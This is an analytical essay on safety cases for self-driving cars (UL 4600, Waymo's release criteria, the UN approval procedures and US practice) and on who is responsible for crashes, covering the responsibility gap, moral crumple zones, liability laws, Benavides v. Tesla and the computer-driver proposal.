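UL 4600, from the American organisation Underwriters Laboratories, is a voluntary standard for autonomous products. It lists claims that a safety case should support and topics its authors should consider. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) gives an example from a draft of the standard. To claim that a car perceives its surroundings well enough, a company must provide at least the rates at which the car misses real objects and detects objects that aren't there. But UL 4600 has no pass/fail criteria for safety, as *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (2024) points out.

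The standard also leaves the definition of "safe" to whoever writes the safety case, according to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), so two companies can comply and accept quite different risks. The standard does strongly recommend adding up the risks from all hazards instead of accepting each one separately. Suppose a company will tolerate 10 serious injuries per billion miles, and its engineers find 50 hazards that would each cause one over that distance. Each looks small, but together they would cause five times as many injuries as the company tolerates.

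UL 4600 requires companies to keep checking the argument after launch with safety performance indicators. An indicator is a measurement with a limit and should be tied to a particular claim or assumption. For the freeway argument, the company could track the share of closures that its cars enter, how long remote staff take to answer and how often cars meet a closure that isn't on the list. If answers started taking two minutes, the company would know that its fourth sub-claim had lost support, even if no car had hit anyone. A rising crash rate would reveal the problem much later and might not point to the cause.

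*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) objects that published examples of indicators often don't explain how each one contributes to safety. It also proposes further indicators to monitor whether the original ones perform as expected. Such monitoring is useful because an indicator can fail without anyone noticing. For example, a count of how often cars brake late for the road closures they detect will stay at zero if they detect none. The company could catch this by comparing its cars' detections with the road authority's records of closures.

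### How Waymo judges the remaining risk

Waymo has published its method for building a safety case, but not the safety case itself. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) takes the absence of unreasonable risk as the top claim and divides the hazards into three kinds. Architectural hazards, such as a blind spot between sensors, come from the design of the vehicle and its equipment. Behavioural hazards, such as passing too close to someone, come from how the car drives. Operational hazards, such as a stranger getting into a car, come from running the service.

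For behaviour, they sort each acceptance criterion by five questions:

- How severe could the harm be?
- Did the car start the conflict, or did it respond to somebody else's move?
- Does the criterion concern obeying the law, avoiding conflicts or avoiding collisions?
- Is the car in full working order or degraded?
- Does the criterion apply to single events or only to totals?

The answers show what a method does not cover. For example, Waymo's collision tests against the NIEON model cover only conflicts that other road users start. Waymo therefore needs other evidence about dangerous moves by its own car, such as driving into a lane where people are working.

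For each criterion, the safety case has to argue both that the criterion is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the car meets it. In Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Waymo's staff set out the twelve criteria they use before approving a release:

| Criterion | What Waymo assesses |
| --- | --- |
| System safety | Hazards from faults, insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse |
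| Cybersecurity | Possible attacks and their consequences |
| Verification and validation | Whether requirements have passed their tests, and the risk from those that haven't |
| Collision avoidance | Responses to other people's dangerous moves, compared with a model driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Crashes per million miles at each severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
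| Traffic rules | Test scores, and rates of violation per mile or of success per encounter |
| Vulnerable road users | Combined evidence about pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Situations that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity | The worst plausible result of each software bug |
| Risk management | Risks from missing or inadequate requirements |
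| Field safety | Problems that emerge in service |

The risk management criterion addresses incomplete specifications. Waymo compares the behaviour it intended with the behaviour it observes or expects from simulation, and treats a mismatch as a possible gap in the requirements. This is a good way to find a gap once someone has seen the car behave strangely, but it won't reveal a situation that hasn't come up on the road or in simulation. The criterion on traffic rules can include the success rate per encounter, which outsiders would need to judge the 2025 school-bus update.

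Waymo sets a target for each criterion before each evaluation, but doesn't combine the results into one score. Favarò and colleagues consider a fully numerical total impossible at present, so Waymo cannot add up the results as fully as UL 4600 recommends. The person responsible for each method reports its results, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board can also approve a release with limits, such as fewer miles, a gradual rollout or a narrower ODD. No criterion has formal priority over the others, though single events have blocked or restricted deployments.

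Judgement of this kind can account for things a formula would miss, but it could also let an excellent crash rate make up for a poor result on traffic rules. Nobody outside the company can check whether that has happened, because the 2025 paper omits the targets. Favarò and colleagues want industry and regulators to agree first on what to measure and then on minimum benchmarks. Until then, it is hard to tell from events such as the closed-lane incidents whether Waymo's cars missed the company's target or met one that was too loose.

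Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety case programme over several months by reading its policies and interviewing staff. The auditors found that the programme followed an industry consortium's best practice for assessing safety cases and satisfied ISO 15026-2, an international standard for arguments of this kind. Waymo describes this as an audit of how it builds and manages its safety case, and a company can follow a good process and still overlook situations such as police traffic breaks.

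TÜV SÜD also audited Waymo's remote assistance, including training, and spent several days on site. Waymo said in its announcement that the car doesn't rely solely on what remote staff tell it. Two months later, a remote agent's wrong answer led a stopped car to drive past a school bus in Austin. The mistake shows how little a process audit can guarantee about a particular decision, though one mistake among many thousands of answers doesn't show that the auditors were wrong about the programme.

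### The United Nations procedures

The UN's vehicle forum voted on 24 June 2026 for two parallel texts that make the safety case central to approval. They took about ten years to finalise and avoid a single performance figure, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an article by a law firm. Besides requiring a competent and careful standard of driving, the texts set out a procedure, which Inside Global Tech (2026) and UN News describe in similar terms:

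1. The manufacturer sets up a safety management system, which is its organisation and procedures for controlling risk throughout the system's life. Auditors check it.
2. The manufacturer shows that its test methods are credible, including its simulators.
3. It tests the system in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. Regulators check whether its scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions.
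4. It presents a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence, which an approval authority or a designated assessor reviews.
5. After launch, it monitors the vehicles and reports significant safety events. The vehicles must also record safety data.

An outside reviewer could ask the freeway company about police traffic breaks before any car encountered one, but only if the reviewer thought of the question. The reports required after launch are partly meant to reveal problems that nobody asked about beforehand.

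The two texts differ in legal status. One is a Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that the forum's vote formally establishes such a text. Each member is then expected to begin the process of putting some or all of it into national law, or to tell the forum why it cannot. The text binds no manufacturer until a country puts it into law.

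The other is UN Regulation No. 185, under a 1958 agreement that the European Union, Japan and South Korea apply. Despite the vote in June, it was still a draft in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the agreement's members of it on 30 July. It will count as adopted six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the members object by then. It would enter into force that day, except in countries that have objected or given notice that they will not apply it yet. UN News's report in June that the new rules would take effect in about a month cannot be right for Regulation 185.

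Countries that apply a UN Regulation recognise one another's approvals, so a lenient review in one country could affect roads in many others. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that Switzerland asked whether the draft's competence requirements for approval authorities also covered authorities that receive an approval, and Britain's representative answered that they covered only the authority granting it. Mutual recognition saves each country from repeating a long technical review, but some countries may accept a safety case that their own officials lack the expertise to question.

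Work on a second version has already begun. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed amendments that include an emergency recovery plan for failures affecting a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Such a plan would have been relevant to the San Francisco power cut. Another document in the series lists testing whether the safety case is suitable as an area that needs more work.

### American federal practice

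The United States helped to write the UN texts, but its own system starts from a different place:

| | UN Regulation 185, once in force | US federal practice in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before launch | An authority must approve the type of vehicle | The manufacturer certifies its own vehicles |
| Safety case | Required and reviewed | Not required |
| Driving standard | At least a competent and careful human driver | No rule specific to automated driving |
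| After launch | Monitoring and reports by the manufacturer | Crash reports, investigations and recalls |

In May 2026, Inside Global Tech noted that no federal safety rule for automated driving systems was in force. In January, NHTSA had asked the public whether the UN text was technically feasible, whether it conflicted with existing American standards and how it would affect innovation. The agency continued to respond to problems after they occurred, as with its November query into Waymo's school-bus update. State governments provide some of the missing regulation, as when California barred Waymo from the state's freeways.

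The American approach has some advantages. NHTSA can judge a system by how it performs on real roads, and companies can deploy a good system without waiting for officials to review its safety case. But the public is exposed to the risk while the evidence accumulates, and a regulator without the safety case has to reconstruct the company's reasoning from recall reports.

A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would move federal law towards the UN model by requiring manufacturers to develop a safety case and make it available to regulators (Sidley, *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*). A House panel advanced it by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026 (Briceno, 2026, *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*). An earlier draft, reported by Smart Cities Dive in January, would have let manufacturers certify their own safety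 cases and barred states from regulating vehicles with one on file, with possible exceptions for vehicles already in use. Under that draft, nobody outside the company would have had to find the safety case convincing before launch, and a state's power to order cars off its freeways would have depended on the exceptions.

### Whether the argument deserves trust

The company that writes a safety case knows the system best, but it also gains the most from a favourable conclusion. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge that this criticism may apply to Waymo's format. They also accept that a well-made argument doesn't imply a good driving system, because it may only reflect skilled writing.

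In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe. This happened even though an outside company had acted as independent adviser. A robotaxi company with a good crash record over hundreds of millions of miles could easily make the same assumption about a hazard its cars have rarely met.

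Waymo has tried to counter this bias. Its tables have one column for the limitations of each argument and another for alternatives, with the reasons for rejecting them. Different people write the safety case and run the test methods, and a separate internal reviewer looks for bias. These precautions are worthwhile, especially the column for alternatives, because somebody has to write down an objection to fill it in. But all these people work for Waymo, and those who write the objections also write the replies.

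Confidence in the top claim is also hard to judge. Suppose engineers are 95% sure of each of the four sub-claims about closed lanes. The chance that all four are true could be anywhere from 80% to 95%, depending on how the errors are related. With 20 such sub-claims, that chance could be as low as zero. These figures may understate the car's safety, because a false sub-claim doesn't always make the car dangerous. Still, a reviewer who finds every step convincing can be too confident in the conclusion. Waymo's reviewers receive a discussion of the strength and quality of each method's results, which is more honest than an invented percentage but difficult to compare between releases.

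Secrecy makes a safety case harder to check. The evidence in Waymo's tables consists of links to internal documents. Companies have good reason to keep some of their evidence private, since a detailed list of weaknesses would help competitors and attackers. Confidential review by an authority, as under the UN rules, solves part of the problem. A company could also publish its main claims, its indicators and their limits without revealing any software. Anyone could then see whether a fleet had exceeded, for example, the company's limit for entering closed lanes.

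There is little evidence so far that any of these remedies works. Ratiu and colleagues describe their proposal as initial work, and Favarò and colleagues explain why they added the extra columns but do not test whether reviewers find more mistakes with them. A regulator could run such a test without much difficulty by planting known errors, such as a missing type of lane closure, in a set of safety cases and counting how many each kind of reviewer finds.

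## Who is responsible for correct behaviour

Every reviewer can accept a safety case that omits the situation in which somebody gets hurt. Suppose a man is carrying a large mirror across a side street as a driverless taxi approaches. The mirror reflects empty road, so the car's cameras and lidar register clear road where he is walking, and the car hits him at 20 mph and breaks his leg. His shoes and fingers are visible around the mirror's edges, but nobody at the company has thought to test for a pedestrian behind one.

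### Cause, blame, payment and repair

People who ask who is responsible for this crash may want to know any of four things:

| Sense of "responsible" | Question | Answer for the mirror crash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cause | Whose actions led to the injury? | The engineers who chose the sensors, the managers who launched the service and the man who crossed the road all contributed |
| Blame | Who did something wrong? | Possibly nobody, if a careful company would also have missed the hazard |
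| Payment | Who has to compensate the man? | Whoever the law names, such as an insurer, even if that party did nothing wrong |
| Duty to prevent or repair | Who has to look for such hazards and fix them? | Mainly the company, because nobody else can change the software |

In ordinary life too, the questions of who caused a crash, who is to blame for it and who pays often have different answers. If a driver's brakes fail a week after a proper service and the car crashes, the driver has caused the crash but is not to blame for it, and an insurer may pay.

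Blame and the duty to repair are connected, because what a company knows changes what it ought to do. Before the crash, the company had a general duty to search for unfamiliar hazards but perhaps no specific duty to test mirrors. If it leaves the software alone now that it knows about mirrors, and a second man is hurt, it is to blame, even though the two crashes look the same on video.

A situation that nobody foresaw may still have been foreseeable. Uber's engineers, for example, could easily have foreseen that people cross roads away from crossings. Engineers have long known that mirrors deflect laser pulses, so a court might decide that the company should have thought of somebody carrying one.

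### The responsibility gap

The best-known argument that learning machines cause harm for which nobody is responsible comes from the philosopher Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). It runs roughly as follows:

1. It is unjust to hold people responsible for something unless they had enough control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
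2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict everything it will do, because it changes its own rules as it learns.
3. Therefore, nobody has enough control over some of the machine's actions.
4. Therefore, it is unjust to hold anybody responsible for those actions.
5. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.
6. Therefore, society faces a growing number of harms for which it cannot justly hold anybody responsible.

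Matthias explains that an operating manual normally transfers control from the maker to the user by setting out what the machine will do. People who burn their house down with a candle are responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. A learning machine can do things that no manual lists. In one of his examples, a lift system learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The operator gave no such command, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it.

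Premise 2 fits robotaxis less well than it fits the lift. Matthias was mainly concerned with machines that keep learning while people use them, whereas Waymo assesses each software release and a board approves it before it reaches the fleet, so somebody has chosen to use that version. Matthias could reply that a neural network is hard to inspect even after it stops learning, since engineers can find out what it has learned only by testing it. The mirror crash supports this reply, because nobody learned of the hazard through the approval.

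A more serious objection is that developers choose to deploy the machine knowing that it is unpredictable. Somebody who lets an excitable dog loose in a playground doesn't know which child it will bite, but is still to blame for the bite. Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without adequately warning of their dangers, but treats this as a separate matter. He also dismisses statistics, because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly does not guarantee that a given lift will. But a company needs that kind of statistic to decide whether to launch. If it launches expecting a certain number of injuries per million miles, it has accepted that risk, even if it cannot say who will be hurt or how.

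Even if this objection makes somebody answerable for the launch, some crashes would still be nobody's fault. If the company had good evidence that its cars would injure far fewer people than human drivers do, launching them was probably right, and the man with the mirror was unlucky. As Matthias himself says, society already lives with blameless accidents. If a technician on Earth loses a Mars rover in a sandstorm, nobody is responsible and everyone shares the cost. He worries that such cases will become common.

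The other main objection is that society can assign duties in advance. Matthias deliberately treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, but premise 1 is much more convincing for blame than for payment. An employer often has to pay for an employee's careless driving without having controlled the van. Few people find this unjust, partly because the employer knew the rule when it sent the van out. A law can close the gap for payment by naming the payer before any crash, and it can assign the duty to repair in the same way. The argument therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that there may sometimes be nobody to blame, because the law can always give somebody the duty to pay and to fix the fault.

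Even when someone was responsible, it can be hard to find out afterwards who it was, and this can look like a responsibility gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the difficulty grows with the complexity of the system. Perhaps one engineer did suggest testing mirrors and a manager cut the test to save time. Somebody would then be to blame, but the injured man would have little chance of finding out who. If the company as a whole is held responsible, he doesn't need to find out.

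### The moral crumple zone

A company can also escape blame when people blame whoever was nearest the controls. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of an impact. The human operator has limited control over the automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Newspapers blamed the operators, who had shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the level of cooling water, and the operators inferred it from a reading that was wrong. Elish also describes aviation certification rules under which an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilots a specified time to take over. Any failure in the handover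 is then the pilots' failure by definition, even though research shows that people are bad at taking over suddenly after watching for a long time.

Elish does not think this happens after every accident. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the public blamed the software. The machine had indicated to its operators that it had delivered no dose, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the story became widely known.

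Elish suspected that the safety operator in Uber's fatal 2018 crash would become a moral crumple zone. Soon after the crash, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the operator were possible. Within two weeks of the crash, Uber settled with members of the family of Elaine Herzberg, who was killed. In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for charging the company. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

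The concept fits this case only in part. The operator could have braked or steered at any time, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The operator was wrong to look at a phone and could have chosen not to. But Uber's staff had decided to restrict the car's automatic braking and to put one operator in each car instead of two. They relied on a person to watch an automated system for hours, which Elish's sources show people do poorly. The criminal case dealt with the operator's phone use and not with those decisions. The operator deserved some blame, but blame was misattributed because the criminal courts assigned none to anyone else.

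Elish expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a well-publicised accident, before the technical causes are known. In this case, the indictment came after the NTSB had published a detailed account of the software's failures, so the blame did not shift even once those causes were known. A more likely explanation is that prosecutors can prove one person's careless act much more easily than carelessness in a design process involving dozens of people.

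This risk remains in driverless services because remote staff can fill the same role. The agent in Michigan who told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals was clearly wrong, but Waymo had designed a system in which one wrong answer could send a stopped car past the bus.

### How the law assigns these duties

Legislators have started to decide in advance who pays and who repairs. The injured man's position depends on where he was crossing the road:

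| Law | Who compensates him | What he has to prove | Who has to keep the car safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | The vehicle's insurer | The car was driving itself and caused his injury | The authorised entity and the licensed operator |
| Germany | The vehicle's keeper, through an insurer | The car's operation caused his injury | The keeper, the manufacturer and a technical supervisor |
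| EU Product Liability Directive | The manufacturer | A defect caused his injury | The manufacturer, which is also liable for defective or missing updates |
| United States | The company that made or operated the car | Negligence or a defect, depending on the claim | The manufacturer, through recalls |

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates three roles. The authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives for as long as the authorisation lasts. Regulators can fine it, order it to fix problems or withdraw the authorisation. A user-in-charge is a person in the vehicle who could drive but isn't driving. This person commits no offence if the car runs a red light while driving itself, but must take over in time if the car signals them to. They also remain responsible for things like insurance and seat belts. On journeys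 without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the vehicle and deal with problems such as breakdowns. Much of this depends on regulations that the government is still writing.

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays the injured person first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. This leaves the difficult argument about software to two companies with lawyers and engineers rather than to the injured person.

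Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving still requires the keeper, the person or company that runs the vehicle, to pay for injuries from its operation without proof of fault, up to a limit. The limit for personal injury is €10 million per accident when the car drives autonomously, twice the ordinary amount. The law also requires a technical supervisor, a person who can switch the vehicle off remotely and approve unusual manoeuvres. If the car behind the broken-down van can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it stops and proposes a manoeuvre, such as crossing the solid line, and the supervisor decides. The supervisor is then answerable for the exception, but could become a moral crumple zone if the car supplies poor information.

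The new EU Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including software that the manufacturer updates after the sale. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. An injured person must normally prove the defect and its link to the injury, but courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causal link that the injured person has shown to be likely.

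Manufacturers still have a defence for defects that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed, unless a member state removes it. The defence depends on what anyone could have discovered, not on what the company thought of, so it would probably fail for the mirror.

Gless and Ligeti (2023) observe in *Regulating Driving Automation in the European Union* that the EU had proposed rules on vehicles, AI and civil liability, but none on criminal liability. Britain has gone further by making it an offence for a company to withhold safety information or give false safety information, with heavier penalties if somebody dies or is seriously injured. The offence does not cover a company's failure to foresee a hazard.

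American law has no single scheme for assigning responsibility. An injured person can sue for negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care, or for a defective product. Separately, a manufacturer must report a safety defect to NHTSA, notify owners and fix the defect for free, whether or not anyone has been hurt. Tesla's recall over rolling stops, for example, did not follow any known crash. A recall doesn't compensate anyone or require the company to accept blame. In December 2023, Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but still recalled about two million cars to strengthen the checks on whether drivers using its Autopilot system were paying attention.

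Traffic fines are hard to apply to driverless cars because most laws direct them at a driver. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but had nobody to ticket. Under rules that took effect in July 2026, California police can issue a notice of violation to the company instead. The company has to report it to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict or suspend the company's permit. The notice carries no automatic fine, so it serves more to get the company to fix the fault than to punish it. It also works best for exact rules, because an officer can more easily establish that a car passed a stopped school bus than that it drove too fast past a row of parked vehicles.

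### Benavides v. Tesla

The most important American verdict so far concerned driver assistance. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, a Level 2 system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the victims in earlier cases of this kind were not third parties.

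The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the evidence on each side. McGee had overridden Autopilot's 45 mph limit by pressing the accelerator. He knew he was responsible for the car, and told the police he had looked down and run the stop sign. But the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, and it neither braked nor warned him about them. According to Tesla's manual, Autopilot's steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet the car let him use it on a two-lane rural road. In the three months he had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention, and he could restore it by pulling over and shifting into park and back into drive.

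Tesla had written down an operational design domain but had not made the car enforce it. The company argued that this was normal in 2019, when industry guidance left drivers to decide where to use a Level 2 system, and that manufacturers don't have to make products foolproof. The plaintiffs answered that General Motors already restricted its comparable system to approved roads.

The argument about causation was closer. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone and crashed without Autopilot, but maintained that its design had made him complacent. McGee testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. Judge Beth Bloom ruled that an injury can have several legal causes, so McGee's admitted carelessness did not automatically clear Tesla. According to Fortune (2025), she dismissed the claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation.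 The claims about Autopilot's design and Tesla's warnings went to trial.

In August 2025, the jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports, and Tesla owed only its share:

| Part of the award against Tesla | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Compensation for Benavides's estate | $19.5 million |
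| Compensation for Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million |
| Total | About $243 million |

The figures come from Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. McGee, who bore the rest of the fault, had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla bore a third of the fault but owed far more than a third of the losses, because the punitive damages were for Tesla alone.

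Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to reject the verdict, or at least to cut the punitive damages to about $128 million, three times the compensation Tesla owed. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that punishing a company for leaving out further safety features will discourage it from offering any.

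The first of these arguments is weaker than it sounds. General Motors' system might not have braked for the Tahoe either, but if Autopilot had been unavailable there, McGee might have been watching the road. The second is stronger, since a manufacturer could avoid this kind of claim by selling a car with no assistance at all, but a jury can reasonably distinguish between a company that omits a feature and one that lets people use it where it tells them in the manual not to.

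This verdict doesn't apply directly to robotaxis. McGee was legally the driver, so the jury had to decide whether Tesla had made it too easy for a human to stop driving, not how well software should drive. In the mirror crash, nobody was in the driver's seat to be assigned two-thirds of the fault, as McGee was, and the central issue would be how the software drove.

### What the injured man has to prove

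Someone injured by a self-driving car in Britain or Germany can win compensation without anybody defining good driving, because they have to show only that the car caused the injury. But the question of what counts as good driving arises when their insurer or the car keeper's insurer tries to recover the money from the manufacturer, and whenever somebody has to decide whether the company was to blame or whether the software needs repair. In the United States, it arises at the start of the injured person's claim.

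In a product liability case over a car's design, the plaintiff has to prove that the design was defective. Florida, whose law applied in *Benavides*, uses two tests. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in normal or foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger and leaving out that design made the product unreasonably unsafe. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida noted that plaintiffs have to prove design defects through expert testimony.

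The man's experts might propose an extra thermal camera, or software that looks for feet below unidentified objects. They would have to show that the alternative was practical when the company made the car and that it would have detected him in time. The company could answer that such software would also make the car brake for shop windows and puddles. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce makes a similar objection to automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. The trial would then be about sensor design, even though the man's complaint is that a car hit him.

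William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer, think a product liability trial is the wrong way to handle an ordinary road crash. In *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (2023), Koopman argues that product liability should keep its usual role but should not be the only remedy for everyday mishaps. In *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen propose a legal fiction called the computer driver. A court would find the computer driver negligent whenever it drove with less care than we would expect of an attentive and unimpaired human driver in similar circumstances. The manufacturer would be responsible for that negligence, as Koopman explained in testimony that AutoVision News reported.

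Lawyers already know how to argue such a case. As Glassbrook, Northey and Milligan (2019), in *A Practical Guide to the Law of Driverless Cars*, explain, people who sue a human driver in Britain have to show that the driver owed them a duty of care, which is rarely in dispute. They then have to show that the driver breached this duty and that the breach caused their injury. For the mirror crash, the two approaches compare as follows:

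| | Design defect | Computer driver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the court judges | The design of the car | How the car drove on that street |
| Standard | Consumer expectations or a better design | An attentive, unimpaired human driver |
| Main evidence | Experts on sensors and software | Video of the street and a record of the car's speed and braking |
| What the man has to show | The car was unreasonably dangerous, and this caused his injury | A human driver would have noticed his shoes and slowed down |
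| The company's best answer | No practical design would have done better | A careful human would have hit him too |

The man's claim against the computer driver is the easier one to make. Jurors can watch the video, see the shoes under the mirror and decide whether they would have slowed down. His claim doesn't depend on whether the fault lay in a camera, a training set or a missing requirement, or on whether anybody at the company could have foreseen it. The company still has to find the fault and repair it.

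A design-defect claim can also succeed where a negligence claim fails. Suppose the crash happened at night and the mirror hid the man completely. An attentive human would also have hit him, so the computer driver was not negligent. But if a cheap thermal camera would have detected him and competitors already fitted one, he could still win a design-defect case. Product liability can require a machine to do better than a person where better engineering is available, which is a good reason to keep both kinds of claim.

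Widen and Koopman (2023), in *Winning the Imitation Game*, give another reason for treating the software as a driver. In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicle equipment and the states regulate drivers. If the law treats driving software as equipment, responsibility for deciding who is liable could shift from the states to the federal government without anyone having chosen this.

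The idea is harder to apply when a human and a computer share the driving. Koopman's short version of the rule gives the computer driver the duty of care while it is steering. At Key Largo, Autopilot was steering while McGee pressed the accelerator, so the rule applied literally would put the duty on the software, even though McGee had agreed to supervise it. Widen and Koopman's *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* therefore distinguishes testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional driving, with rules for when responsibility passes from one driver to the other. For part of a handover, the human could not be found guilty of contributory negligence, which would otherwise reduce the compensation. This would prevent a company from shifting the blame to its customer by handing over control a second before a crash.

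Under the proposal, a company pays for each crash that a careful driver would have avoided, even if its cars are safer overall than careful drivers. The company could object that it gets no credit for the crashes its cars prevent. Courts treat people the same way, however, and a driver who runs somebody over cannot offer thirty years of careful driving as a defence. The company still benefits from the crashes its cars prevent, because it receives no claims for them.

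The computer-driver test also leaves part of the standard undefined. An attentive and unimpaired driver is not necessarily cautious, but the proposal's "level of care" could still require slowing down beside parked cars in case a child is hidden behind them. A jury would have to decide whether slowing down was required, and it would do so only after a child had been hurt.
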